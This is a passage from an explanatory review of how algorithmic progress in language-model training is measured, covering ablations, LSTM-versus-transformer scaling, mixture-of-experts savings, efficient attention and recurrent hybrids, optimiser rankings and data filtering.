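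The figures for multi-query and sparse attention at the larger size are also hard to reconcile with the reported losses. Both variants reached a lower loss than the baseline, which should give a gain of at least 1 under the stated definition. Every run stopped after 50,000 steps, while a full-size model of this kind trains for about 600,000. Dividing the methods into groups is useful, but two neighbouring sizes are too few to decide which group a method belongs in.

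FlashAttention saved almost no operations but cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one.

### Changing one part at a time

Researchers at MIT made a more detailed attempt to identify which innovations had produced the 22,000× gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a model to see how much it contributes.

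The model was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The MIT team replaced newer components with older ones, adjusted the learning rate (the size of each training update) for each variant, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach. That loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, so these were very weak language models.

| Older choice | Newer choice | Gain |
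|---|---|---|
| GeLU, a function applied inside each layer | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary encoding | 1.44× |
| Normalisation after attention | Normalisation before attention | 1.87× |
| Layer normalisation | RMSNorm, a simpler version | 1.09× |
| Older schedules for the learning rate | Cosine schedule | Under 1.05× |
| SGD, a basic optimiser | AdamW | 1.67× |

Most of these gains are small, and a few changes account for much of the total. The MIT team also found that papers introducing a method usually reported larger gains than later papers that tested it as one of several methods. For rotary encoding, Sanderson and colleagues estimated 1.7× from the original paper, while another group measured 1.1× to 1.3×.

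The measured gain from a new optimiser depends on how carefully researchers set up the older one it is compared with. SGD performed very badly when each adjustment used a batch of more than 128 passages of text. The 1.67× figure comes from a batch of 64 and other settings that earlier work recommended for SGD. With settings less suited to SGD, AdamW would have looked much better by comparison.

### Gains that do not multiply

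Researchers usually assume that separate efficiency gains multiply. To test this, the MIT team built a "retro" transformer that combined four older design choices: GeLU, sinusoidal encoding, layer normalisation after attention, and an older learning-rate schedule. The separate ablations implied that the modern version would be 3.55× as efficient, but the measured gain was only 1.33×.

The measured gain from an LSTM to the modern transformer was 7.9×, while multiplying the individual gains gave 21.7×. Replacing the LSTM with the retro transformer gave roughly 6×, and the four later changes multiplied that by 1.33.

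The team's explanation is that components work best with others of their own generation. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine would exaggerate how much engines had improved. Similarly, an old normalisation method may reduce performance more in a modern transformer than in an old one.

It is less certain how far the combined gain falls short of the product of the separate gains. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted across several model sizes. Individual training runs gave 2.7×, much closer to the predicted 3.55×. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, the gains multiplied almost exactly. At the smaller size, the three improvements gave 3.48× when used together, and the product of their separate gains was 3.65×.

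These innovations explain very little of a 22,000× gain. The MIT team used other studies' estimates of about 2× for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), 3× for better data and 1.6× for better tokenisation. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9× gives about 76×.

### How LSTMs and transformers scale

The MIT team next tested whether the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with compute. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million on the same kind of web text, using 40 tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate at several model sizes and used the trend to set it for the rest. For each architecture, they subtracted an assumed minimum loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve to the lowest losses at each level of compute, starting from 10^16 FLOP.

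The transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's. An earlier version of the paper put the transformer's advantage at 6.28× for a loss of 5.3 and 26× for a loss of 4.4. The current version raises the first figure to 7.9×. The fourfold increase in the earlier version lies within the range of the experiments, so the evidence that the gain grows does not depend entirely on extrapolation.

By contrast, the modern and retro transformers had nearly the same exponent, and so did transformers trained with AdamW and SGD. This suggests that the four later changes and the optimiser save a roughly constant proportion of compute, at least for such small models. The team did not test every change separately at several sizes, so a gain that grows with compute could have offset one that shrinks.

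Whitfill's objection about differences between developers does not apply here, because one team trained all the models and chose their sizes.

Other evidence on exponents is mixed. The MIT team cites a study of speech models in which transformers also improved faster than LSTMs. But an older study found no difference in how an LSTM and another recurrent network improved with more data. A third study found little difference among several translation models, including one that combined an LSTM with a transformer. Exponents probably differ between some architectures but not others.

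### Correcting the balance between size and data

The other gain that grows with compute in the MIT analysis comes from Chinchilla's division of compute between parameters and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Later work attributed their error partly to their use of small models. They also left out the parameters that turn tokens into vectors, which make up a large share of a small model, and raised the learning rate over the same number of steps at the start of every run, regardless of its length.

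The error wastes a larger share of compute as compute grows. Suppose a model has a reducible loss of 1.0, half from its limited size and half from its limited data, and that each half falls with the cube root of parameters or tokens. With 1,000 times the compute, the correct split increases both about 32-fold and lowers the reducible loss to 0.32. Under the older advice, parameters increase 166-fold but tokens only 5.8-fold, and the reducible loss is 0.37. The correct split would reach 0.37 with about 400 times the original compute instead of 1,000, a gain of 2.5×. With a million times the original compute, the gain is 25×.

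The MIT team made this comparison with realistic constants, assuming the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues is correct. The two splits perform about equally well near 10^20 FLOP, according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a commentary from the research organisation Forethought. The older advice makes models too small for their compute below that point and too large above it. The gap therefore narrows and then widens as compute grows, although it stays below 10× for most of the range from 10^16 to 10^24 FLOP.

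An earlier version of the MIT paper put the gain at 3.7× for 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, compared with 1.6× in the revised paper by Ho and colleagues. The 3.7× figure is measured against developers who had followed the 2020 advice, so part of the gain comes from correcting that mistaken advice.

### Reconstructing the historical gain

To compare their results with the 22,000× estimate, the MIT team extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as the 2023 frontier. The current version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total gain of 3,360× relative to an LSTM.

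On a logarithmic scale, the change from LSTMs to transformers and the better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the total gain, or roughly 1,300×. The other 12% is a gain of about 2.6×, which is the roughly 1.3× from the four later changes to the transformer together, multiplied by the 2× from mixture-of-experts models.

The total gain is 1,300× however it is divided between the transformer and the better balance. The team measured a well-balanced transformer and then used the formula to calculate how a badly balanced one would have performed.

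The 1,300× gain also depends on which model's computation is held fixed. It applies to a transformer that uses 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match. If the LSTM used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP instead, the fitted curves would give a gain of only about 230×. The larger figure is the more natural one to use, because the frontier models in 2023 were transformers.

Earlier versions of the paper gave totals of 6,930× by 2023 and 21,400× by 2025, and other writers still quote these figures (Forethought, for example, uses 21,400×). The current total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× estimate by Ho and colleagues. The MIT team suggests that better data, better tokenisation and many small improvements could explain the difference.

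The MIT paper also dates the 22,000× saving to 2012–2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014–2023. That is 3.0× a year over nine years, or 2.5× a year over eleven.

The two totals roughly agree, but this only weakly confirms either one. The original 95% interval for the halving time implies a gain over nine years of between about 190× and 17 million×, and almost any plausible reconstruction would fall in that range.

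The two papers disagree much more about the transformer. Ho and colleagues put its gain at 6.6× for 10^22 FLOP, while the MIT curves imply hundreds of times or more at about the same scale. (The MIT paper attributes an estimate of 60× to Ho and colleagues, but they were quoting Hernandez and Brown's 61× for translation.) The difference probably comes from the formulas. Ho and colleagues assumed that switching to a transformer lowers loss by the same percentage at every scale. If the advantage actually grows with compute, and compute grows each year, their formula will count part of the growing advantage as progress over time, as if it came from a steady stream of new methods.

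### The choice of baseline

Once gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on which older method serves as the baseline. The MIT team considered a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same methods but more compute each year. Suppose compute grows 4.1× a year and the gain over an LSTM starts at 1,000×:

| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
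|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP | 1,000× | 2× |
| 1 | 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 1,630× | 2× |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 2,660× | 2× |

In this example, efficiency rises 63% a year relative to the LSTM, which is the rate the MIT team calculated, but does not rise relative to the dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token. Nobody discovers anything after year 0. The measured gain comes from the LSTM becoming less efficient relative to the transformer as the models grow.

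Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The first shows how much more compute a developer would need if transformers did not exist. The second is more relevant to a developer who already uses transformers and wants to know how quickly methods are improving. A forecaster who projects the past 63% forward from today's methods could therefore count gains that current models already have.

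Effective compute has the same problem. In the example, it grows about 6.7× a year with the LSTM as the baseline but only 4.1× with the dense transformer. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer as the baseline therefore removes much of the apparent contribution of algorithms.

The zero rate assumes that the saving from mixture-of-experts models is always 2×. Forethought points to later evidence that this saving also grows with compute. If so, progress relative to a dense transformer would be above zero, but the measured rate would still depend on the baseline.

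### Extrapolating from tiny models

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The reconstruction extends the transformer curve to about 65,000 times as much compute, and the LSTM curve even further. With extrapolations this long, the result depends heavily on the curves' exponents.

The 63% yearly growth implies an α/β of about 0.75. The table shows how the extrapolated gain changes with this ratio, assuming a gain of 28× when a transformer uses 10^17 FLOP, about the figure that Forethought quotes from the MIT paper.

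| α/β | Growth in the gain for each tenfold rise in the transformer's compute | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.7× | 4,400× |
| 0.75 | 2.2× | 1,400× |
| 0.80 | 1.8× | 530× |

Changing the LSTM's exponent by about 7% changes the final gain roughly threefold. The assumed minimum loss of 1.9 adds to the uncertainty, because a different minimum would change both exponents. None of the tested models came close enough to a loss of 1.9 to show whether the assumption is right.

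The LSTM's exponent is also harder to check than the transformer's. The MIT team's exponent for the transformer, about 0.094, is close to the 0.092–0.106 that another group found with the same tokeniser, though Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 with a different tokeniser and different data. Researchers have published much less on how to enlarge LSTMs. The MIT team used a standard one-layer LSTM because it did better than two layers at the largest and smallest sizes they tested, but that may not hold for a model thousands of times larger.

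One of the team's adjustments shows how much training settings matter. Older LSTMs usually used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to keep it from memorising a small dataset. Turning dropout off lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. If α is about 0.07, matching that improvement through compute alone would have taken around seven times as much. The team acknowledges that more thorough tuning could narrow the gap with the transformer or change its slope. A setting that helped LSTMs of every size equally would only shrink the gain, but one that helped large LSTMs most would also make it grow more slowly.

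Using passages of only 128 tokens probably also favoured the LSTM, because the transformer's advantage tends to be larger on longer passages. The short passages may have hidden some of the benefit of rotary encoding, which researchers developed partly to handle longer texts.

The frontier of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is also low. It comes from a trend across notable models, but leading models in 2023 used around 10^25 FLOP. Extending the curves that far would make the transformer's gain nine or ten times larger. This is a reason to treat the 3,360× figure as the result for one chosen scale, not as a general measure of progress.

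The experiments did not test changes in data or tokenisation, and the reconstruction leaves out post-training, so gains from these could follow a different pattern. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably also depends on scale, because a model must solve some problems before training can reward it for doing so. But nobody has measured how the compute-equivalent gain from this kind of training changes with scale.

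The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with computation is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular total. The direct comparison shows growth at small scales, and under the formula a small difference in exponents could become a very large gain. It is still uncertain whether the gain at the frontier was 500× or 5,000×.

### Who benefits from a growing gain

If most gains depend on scale, large developers have benefited more than small ones from better methods. With the middle ratio in the table, using a transformer is equivalent to having 28 times the compute for a developer training with 10^17 FLOP, and 1,400 times for one training with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A new architecture could therefore widen the gap between large and small developers even if everyone can read the paper that describes it.

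Using the older figures from the MIT paper, Forethought compares the 21,400× gain between 2017 and 2025 with the 155× developers would have gained if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. With compute fixed at that level, the halving time is about 13 months instead of about 7, and almost all of the 155× gain comes from the transformer. Progress at 10^18 FLOP was much slower after the transformer.

This matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. Forethought cites a draft international agreement that would cap them at 10^24 FLOP and restrict research on algorithms, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls about 3× a year. If much of that fall came from larger training runs, better methods would weaken the cap more slowly than the 3× figure suggests, and there would be less reason to restrict research. This argument assumes future improvements will resemble past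 ones, but Forethought notes that quite different methods could become worthwhile at compute levels nobody has yet reached.

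## Changes to model design since the transformer

No published comparison shows that a later design change saved as much training compute as the transformer did. Mixture-of-experts models come closest. The best-tested estimate of their saving is about 7×, similar to Ho and colleagues' estimate for the transformer. The curves in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the transformer's advantage over the LSTM much higher, at about 77× for the amounts of compute developers used in 2017. Many other changes mainly reduce the memory or time needed to run a trained model.

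### Many subnetworks and a router

After attention, each layer of a transformer passes every token through a small feed-forward network. These networks hold most of the model's parameters and do most of its arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model replaces them with sets of subnetworks, called experts, and gives each set a router. The router multiplies the token's vector by a table of learned parameters to get one score per expert, then sends the token to only the few experts with the highest scores. The layer adds up their outputs, usually giving more weight to higher-scoring experts. The router learns along with the rest of the model, and developers add a rule that discourages it from sending most tokens to the same few experts.

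Suppose a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, has 3 billion parameters. In the hypothetical mixture-of-experts model below, the router selects 8 of 64 experts for each token, and each expert has 0.25 billion parameters across all the layers.

| Parameters | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and other shared parts | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Feed-forward networks, all | 2 billion | 64 × 0.25 = 16 billion |
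| Feed-forward networks, used for one token | 2 billion | 8 × 0.25 = 2 billion |
| Total | 3 billion | 17 billion |
| Active (used for one token) | 3 billion | 3 billion |

The rule of six operations per parameter per token counts only active parameters, so training either model takes about 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP per token. The mixture can learn much more with the same amount of arithmetic per token in training and in use. But its operator must keep all 17 billion parameters in memory, because the next token may need any of them.

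### Estimates from 2× to 40×

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the MIT team based its assumed 2× saving on five earlier studies. Two found savings of less than 2×, one had noisy results, and one found a larger saving but did not compare models at equal compute. The fifth, *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025), compared mixture-of-experts and dense models with the same total number of parameters. This is a much harder test for mixture-of-experts models, because extra parameters are mainly what the experts add. The study found that they could still outperform dense models if they activated a suitable share of their parameters. They had to process more text, but repeating the same text was enough.

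Two other studies, which let the total number of parameters grow, found larger savings. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they held the compute per token fixed and raised the number of experts from 2 to 256. At every budget from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the model that activated the smallest share of its experts had the lowest loss. The saving grew with the budget. Their fitted formula predicted a saving of more than 7× at 10^22 FLOP for a model that activates 3.1% of its experts.

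To check this prediction, Tian and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. They trained both on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model took about 7 times as much compute. The mixture finished with a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on a range of tests. This is the strongest evidence for a saving well above 2×, because the team trained the dense model instead of extrapolating its performance.

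The largest estimates come from Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They divided each expert into several smaller ones and sent each token to proportionally more of them, which keeps the number of active parameters the same but allows more combinations. They fitted this formula to more than 100 training runs:

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

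N and D are again parameters and tokens, and G is the number of small experts that each full-sized expert is split into. A larger G reduces the loss due to limited model size. The fit implies a compute saving of 20× at 10^20 FLOP and more than 40× above 10^25 FLOP.

These two teams disagree even at the same scale. The constants that Tian and colleagues published imply a saving of only about 4.5× at 10^20 FLOP for the design they recommend, rising by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. The higher estimate also depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest model of Krajewski and colleagues had 3.7 billion parameters and the longest run used 130 billion tokens, so no run could have exceeded 3 × 10^21 FLOP even if every parameter had been active. Their fitted minimum loss is 0.47, while other teams usually get 1.7 to 2.0 for web text. That gap is a reason not to trust their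 curves at 10^25 FLOP, even if they fit the tested range well.

The studies also differ in what their formulas include. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists five earlier formulas that each omit at least two of the five variables it considers important, such as the size of the experts. The claim that the saving grows with compute also took time to establish, because a 2022 study had found that experts stopped helping above a certain model size. That study trained every model on 130 billion tokens, which Krajewski and colleagues argue was too little text for the larger models. In their own runs, mixtures needed longer training to become competitive and then gained more from additional text than dense models did. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a more theoretical paper, describes conditions under which adding experts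 mainly changes the scaling law's constants, not its exponents, so the saving would be about the same at every scale.

If the saving is 7× rather than 2×, the MIT team's reconstruction of total progress would rise from 3,360× to roughly 12,000×, assuming the gains multiply. Some of that increase would have come after 2023, though, when the reconstruction ends. The team notes that developers have since found better ways to choose the number of experts.

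### When more experts stop helping

Models with more inactive parameters always looked better when compared by operation count, in the range that Tian and colleagues tested. Sarkar, Tang and Zha found the same at Amazon in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), using mixture-of-experts models with up to 79 billion parameters. Developers therefore can't use operation counts to decide when to stop adding experts.

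The limit comes from hardware. A large mixture spreads its experts over many chips, and chips wait while tokens travel to the right chip and back. Small experts also give each chip less work at a time. Sarkar and colleagues combined a scaling law with a model of how much of a chip's peak speed each design can use, then looked for the best design for four machines with Nvidia B200 chips running for five days. When they ignored the hardware limit, the best design had 98.5% of its parameters inactive for each token, the highest share they considered. On the real machines, that model would run too slowly to process enough text in five days, and a design with a smaller inactive share reached a predicted loss 0.031 lower.

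Some of the selected designs were tested in training runs with up to 250 billion total parameters. The models' ranking by loss reversed when they were compared by hardware time instead of operations. A 7× reduction in operations may therefore reduce the cost by considerably less than 7×.

### Attention that needs less memory

When a transformer writes text, it stores the keys and values of all previous tokens so that it does not have to calculate them again. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text. One layer with 32 sets of keys and values, each with 128 entries, must hold 2 × 32 × 128, or 8,192, numbers for every token. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, compare the memory that different kinds of layer need for a text of about 32,000 tokens:

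| Kind of layer | Numbers stored | Memory per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, 32 sets of keys and values | 268 million | 512 MiB |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 sets | 67 million | 128 MiB |
| Grouped-query attention over the last 4,096 tokens only | 8.4 million | 16 MiB |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design | 0.55 million | 1 MiB |

In grouped-query attention, several sets of queries share one set of keys and values. This is a compromise between full attention and the multi-query attention that Sanderson and colleagues tested, in which all the queries share one set. Latent attention, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, stores one short vector for each token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. If that vector had 512 entries, the 512 MiB in the table would shrink to 32 MiB.

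These changes make the finished model cheaper to run. The chip must read the whole cache for each new token, so a smaller cache saves time as well as memory, and the operator can serve more users on the same chip. The changes save little training compute, because during training the model processes all positions together and does not need the cache.

### Recurrent designs that train in parallel

A cache that never grows requires a different kind of layer. In ordinary attention, softmax compares each new query with every stored key, so the model has to keep them all. Without softmax, the output for a query q would be the sum of each value v multiplied by the dot product of its key k with q. This can be rearranged as

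output = S × q, where S = v₁k₁^T + v₂k₂^T + …

S is a table of fixed size. The model can add each new token to it and then discard that token's key and value. This method is called linear attention because the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

The table gets cluttered when two tokens have similar keys. Suppose the model stores the value 5 under a certain key and later stores 8 under the same key. Linear attention would return the sum, 13. DeltaNet first removes what the table already holds under the new key, so it can return 8. The version of Gated DeltaNet in *Olmo Hybrid* updates the table like this:

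new S = α × S × (I − 2β × kk^T) + vk^T

I is the identity matrix, which leaves S unchanged, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that the model calculates for each token. α fades the whole memory. When 2β is 1, the update completely erases the old entry under k, and when 2β is larger than 1, it reverses the entry's sign. This helps the model keep track of something that switches back and forth, such as whether a light is on after a series of presses of its switch.

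State-space models, such as Mamba, also fade and update a fixed-size memory, but they don't first remove what the memory holds under a particular key. xLSTM gives the LSTM new gates and a larger, table-shaped memory. Most of these designs update their memory only by multiplication and addition, which lets a computer combine many updates in advance. They can therefore train on a whole text in parallel, which the original LSTM could not do.

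The time saved depends on the length of the text. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites work in which linear attention became faster than ordinary attention only from about 8,000 tokens. Recurrent models also have a fixed-size memory that loses information as the text grows, so they are worse at copying a passage or recalling a detail from far back. Many developers therefore use hybrids, which keep some attention layers. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes the attention layers as looking up particular items and the recurrent layers as tracking a changing situation.

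### A hybrid tested on six trillion tokens

Researchers usually compare such designs on small models. The largest models in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), for instance, have 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Merrill and colleagues used more than 300 times as much compute. They took Olmo 3 7B, a transformer whose design and training data are public, and replaced three quarters of its layers with Gated DeltaNet. The replaced layers had attended only to the last 4,096 tokens, so both models have the same proportion of full attention layers. They trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens, and it ran about as fast as the original.

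The hybrid reached the same loss on web text as the transformer with 35% fewer tokens, and the same MMLU score with 49% fewer. At a fixed model size, these are compute savings of about 1.5× and 2×. But a model with 7 billion parameters gains little from more text after several trillion tokens, so the transformer could have used the extra compute better by adding parameters. If the hybrid needs 3.9 trillion tokens to match the transformer's loss at 6 trillion, the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues imply that a transformer with about 26% more parameters could also reach that loss with 3.9 trillion. The compute saving at equal loss would then be closer to 1.3×. This is a rough calculation, since those constants come from other models and data.

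After the main stage of training, the hybrid scored higher than the transformer on mathematics and multiple-choice questions but lower on code and general question answering. After a second stage on selected data, it scored higher in all of these areas, and reached 43.1 on MMLU-Pro compared with the transformer's 36.6. The second-stage comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because Merrill and colleagues filtered the data slightly and doubled the batch size.

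The hybrid's clearest advantage was on long texts. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long inputs, the hybrid scored 76.9 and the transformer 70.9 at 64,000 tokens when both used the same method to handle longer inputs. With a different method, the hybrid reached 85.0. But the transformer was slightly better at 4,000 tokens.

Some large open-weight models now combine these changes. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of full attention. Its largest version is also a mixture of experts, with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Only 15 of its 60 layers need a cache that grows with the text. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and replaces most of its full attention layers with a related recurrent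 design. But Merrill and colleagues wrote in 2026 that developers had not agreed on whether hybrids justify the cost and risk of changing architecture.

### Improvements that fail to transfer

Most proposed changes to the transformer have had much less effect. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google rebuilt many published modifications in one codebase and found that most did not meaningfully improve results. In 2022, Yi Tay and colleagues, also at Google, compared several architectures at different sizes and found that the best at one size was not always the best at another. In the MIT team's ablations, most single changes gave less than a 2× gain.

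A modification can fail to transfer because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the baseline, or because it helps only at some scales. Optimisers are useful for studying this because researchers can change the optimiser without changing the model or its training text.

AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, adjusts each parameter separately. For each one, it keeps a running average m of the gradient (how the loss changes with that parameter) and a running average v of the squared gradient. The step is proportional to m/√v, so a parameter with consistently small gradients moves about as far as one with consistently large gradients. Muon, a newer optimiser, updates a whole matrix of parameters together. It averages the gradients in a similar way, then adjusts the averaged gradient matrix so that it has equal strength in every direction.

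Suppose the gradient of a small matrix stays the same from step to step. The signs below are the gradient's, and both optimisers subtract their result from the parameters.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Step with AdamW | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Step with Muon | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

This gradient has strength 3 along the direction (1, 1) and strength 1 along (1, −1). AdamW's step has no effect along the weaker direction, while Muon's is equally strong along both. Muon works only on matrices, so developers still use AdamW for the remaining parameters.

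### Optimiser rankings at different scales

In a 2025 benchmark by Kaiyue Wen and colleagues, optimisers that work on whole matrices did best on small models but lost much of their advantage over AdamW on larger ones. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) cite this benchmark in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* and found the same with Muon in their own experiments on models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. A gain measured on a small model would therefore have exaggerated what a large developer could save.

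Ferbach and colleagues propose an alternative, ADANA. AdamW usually averages gradients over a fixed number of recent steps, about ten with common settings, while ADANA averages over a period that grows during training, reaching about 1,000 steps by step 8,000. When ADANA used its best settings, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss, and ADANA's advantage increased with model size. But the advantage shrank with scale when the number that controls how strongly the averaged gradients affect each step was 0.75 instead of 0.85. The main experiments also used only one batch size, which was fairly small at about 65,000 tokens per step.

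Batch size can change the ranking too. Developers like large batches because they keep more chips busy at once. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) compared five optimisers on a small language model, using about 1.7 billion training tokens per run and retuning each optimiser at every batch size. SOAP, another optimiser that works on whole matrices, had the lowest loss for batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens. At 2 million it fell to third, with a loss 0.021 higher than that of Shampoo, an older method. Muon beat Shampoo at 512,000 tokens but lost to it at 2 million.

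Their explanation is that a gradient from a small batch is noisy, and an optimiser that boosts weak directions also boosts the noise in them, which may do more harm than good. In a large batch the noise averages out, but the optimiser takes fewer steps for the same amount of text, so progress in every direction matters more. Dang and colleagues proved that changing the batch size can reverse the ranking of two simple optimisers, even when both have the best possible settings.

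Retuning at every batch size takes a lot of compute, so developers often use a rule to adjust the settings. Dang and colleagues tried 216 rules for Muon on a language model and 648 on an image classifier. The best rule for the language model left the learning rates alone and increased weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, in proportion to the batch size. The best rule for the classifier raised the learning rates and left weight decay alone. A developer who tests a new optimiser with borrowed settings could therefore easily reject a good one. These experiments were small, so they are stronger evidence that rankings can change than of which optimiser would win in a very large run.

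### What companies keep private

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish full designs for their leading models. Outsiders don't know how many parameters these models activate for each token, whether they use recurrent layers or which optimisers trained them. One of these companies could have found an unpublished change with a larger saving than any described here.

That record also leaves out failures. A company that tries a promising design in a large run and abandons it has little reason to tell its competitors. Published papers therefore only partly show which small-scale gains survive in the largest runs, where the savings would be worth the most.

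## Gains from better data and from post-training

Since 2019, developers have changed the text that models learn from as well as their architecture, and have added further training after the initial training. Some researchers think the changes to data and post-training account for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress.

### The argument for data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters should divide progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of attributing everything except compute to algorithms. He compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. He writes that their architecture and training setup are practically identical, but Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice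 questions that resemble the benchmarks. Nobody measures knowledge of obscure web content, such as old forum posts, where Llama 2 is probably stronger.

Millidge also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from AI companies as far as he can tell. The companies pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and buy working copies of websites where models can practise tasks.

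Millidge says he is relying on experience and presents no detailed evidence. Qwen3 also had a larger dataset, so part of its advantage in the comparison may come from compute. As a better test, he proposes training old and new model designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

Without such a test, people can explain the same result in different ways. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* noted that Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to match them on a common-sense test. The commenter took this as evidence for better algorithms, but Byrnes replied that Gopher's training collection had about 20 times as much text from books.

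### Old and new designs on old and new data

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment much like the one Millidge proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one public model recipe and one public collection of text. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was that of OLMo 2, an open model. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text with up to 10^19 FLOP, then tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

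| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total compute saving | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| New data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| New model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both | About 15× | 1.57× |

The article describes the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each explains 88% of the variation in scores. If the compute savings were independent, they would multiply to 44×, but the yearly rate for both together implies only about 15×. Both findings can be true, because equal increases in score may not correspond to equal ratios of compute.

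This is the most direct evidence for Millidge's claim, although it comes from very small models. Many design changes are meant to keep large training runs stable or to handle long texts, and an experiment this small would miss most of their value. The choice of benchmarks also matters. The Pile, a collection that includes code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older web pages used for 2019. The researchers think this is because their tests reward knowledge of ordinary English prose, so the two could have ranked differently on a programming test.

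Better data also improves benchmark scores, such as those on exam questions, much more than it improves prediction loss on a fixed set of text, such as Wikipedia articles. Byrnes therefore doubts that better data explains much of the 3× yearly saving that Ho and colleagues estimated from loss. Millidge's argument applies better to the faster rates estimated from benchmarks.

### Choosing which web pages to keep

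Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains a lot of spam, menus and duplicates. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of filtering it by keeping the model and training procedure the same and varying only the data.

Their best method first removes junk with simple rules and deletes duplicates. A small classifier then scores each remaining document by its words and pairs of words, and the method keeps the top 10%. Researchers train the classifier on examples of good documents and random ones. The table gives results for models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 138 billion tokens, so they all took the same compute to train. The score is an average over 22 tests, scaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

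| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| C4, an older public dataset | 34.2 |
| RefinedWeb, filtered by simple rules | 36.9 |
| Classifier, with Wikipedia as the good examples | 35.7 |
| Classifier, with Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 37.5 |
| Classifier, with answers to instructions and popular explanations from Reddit | 41.0 |

The choice of good examples mattered more than having a classifier. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for finding good training text. Removing passages that overlapped with MMLU questions did not lower the MMLU score, so leaked test questions probably don't explain the improvement.

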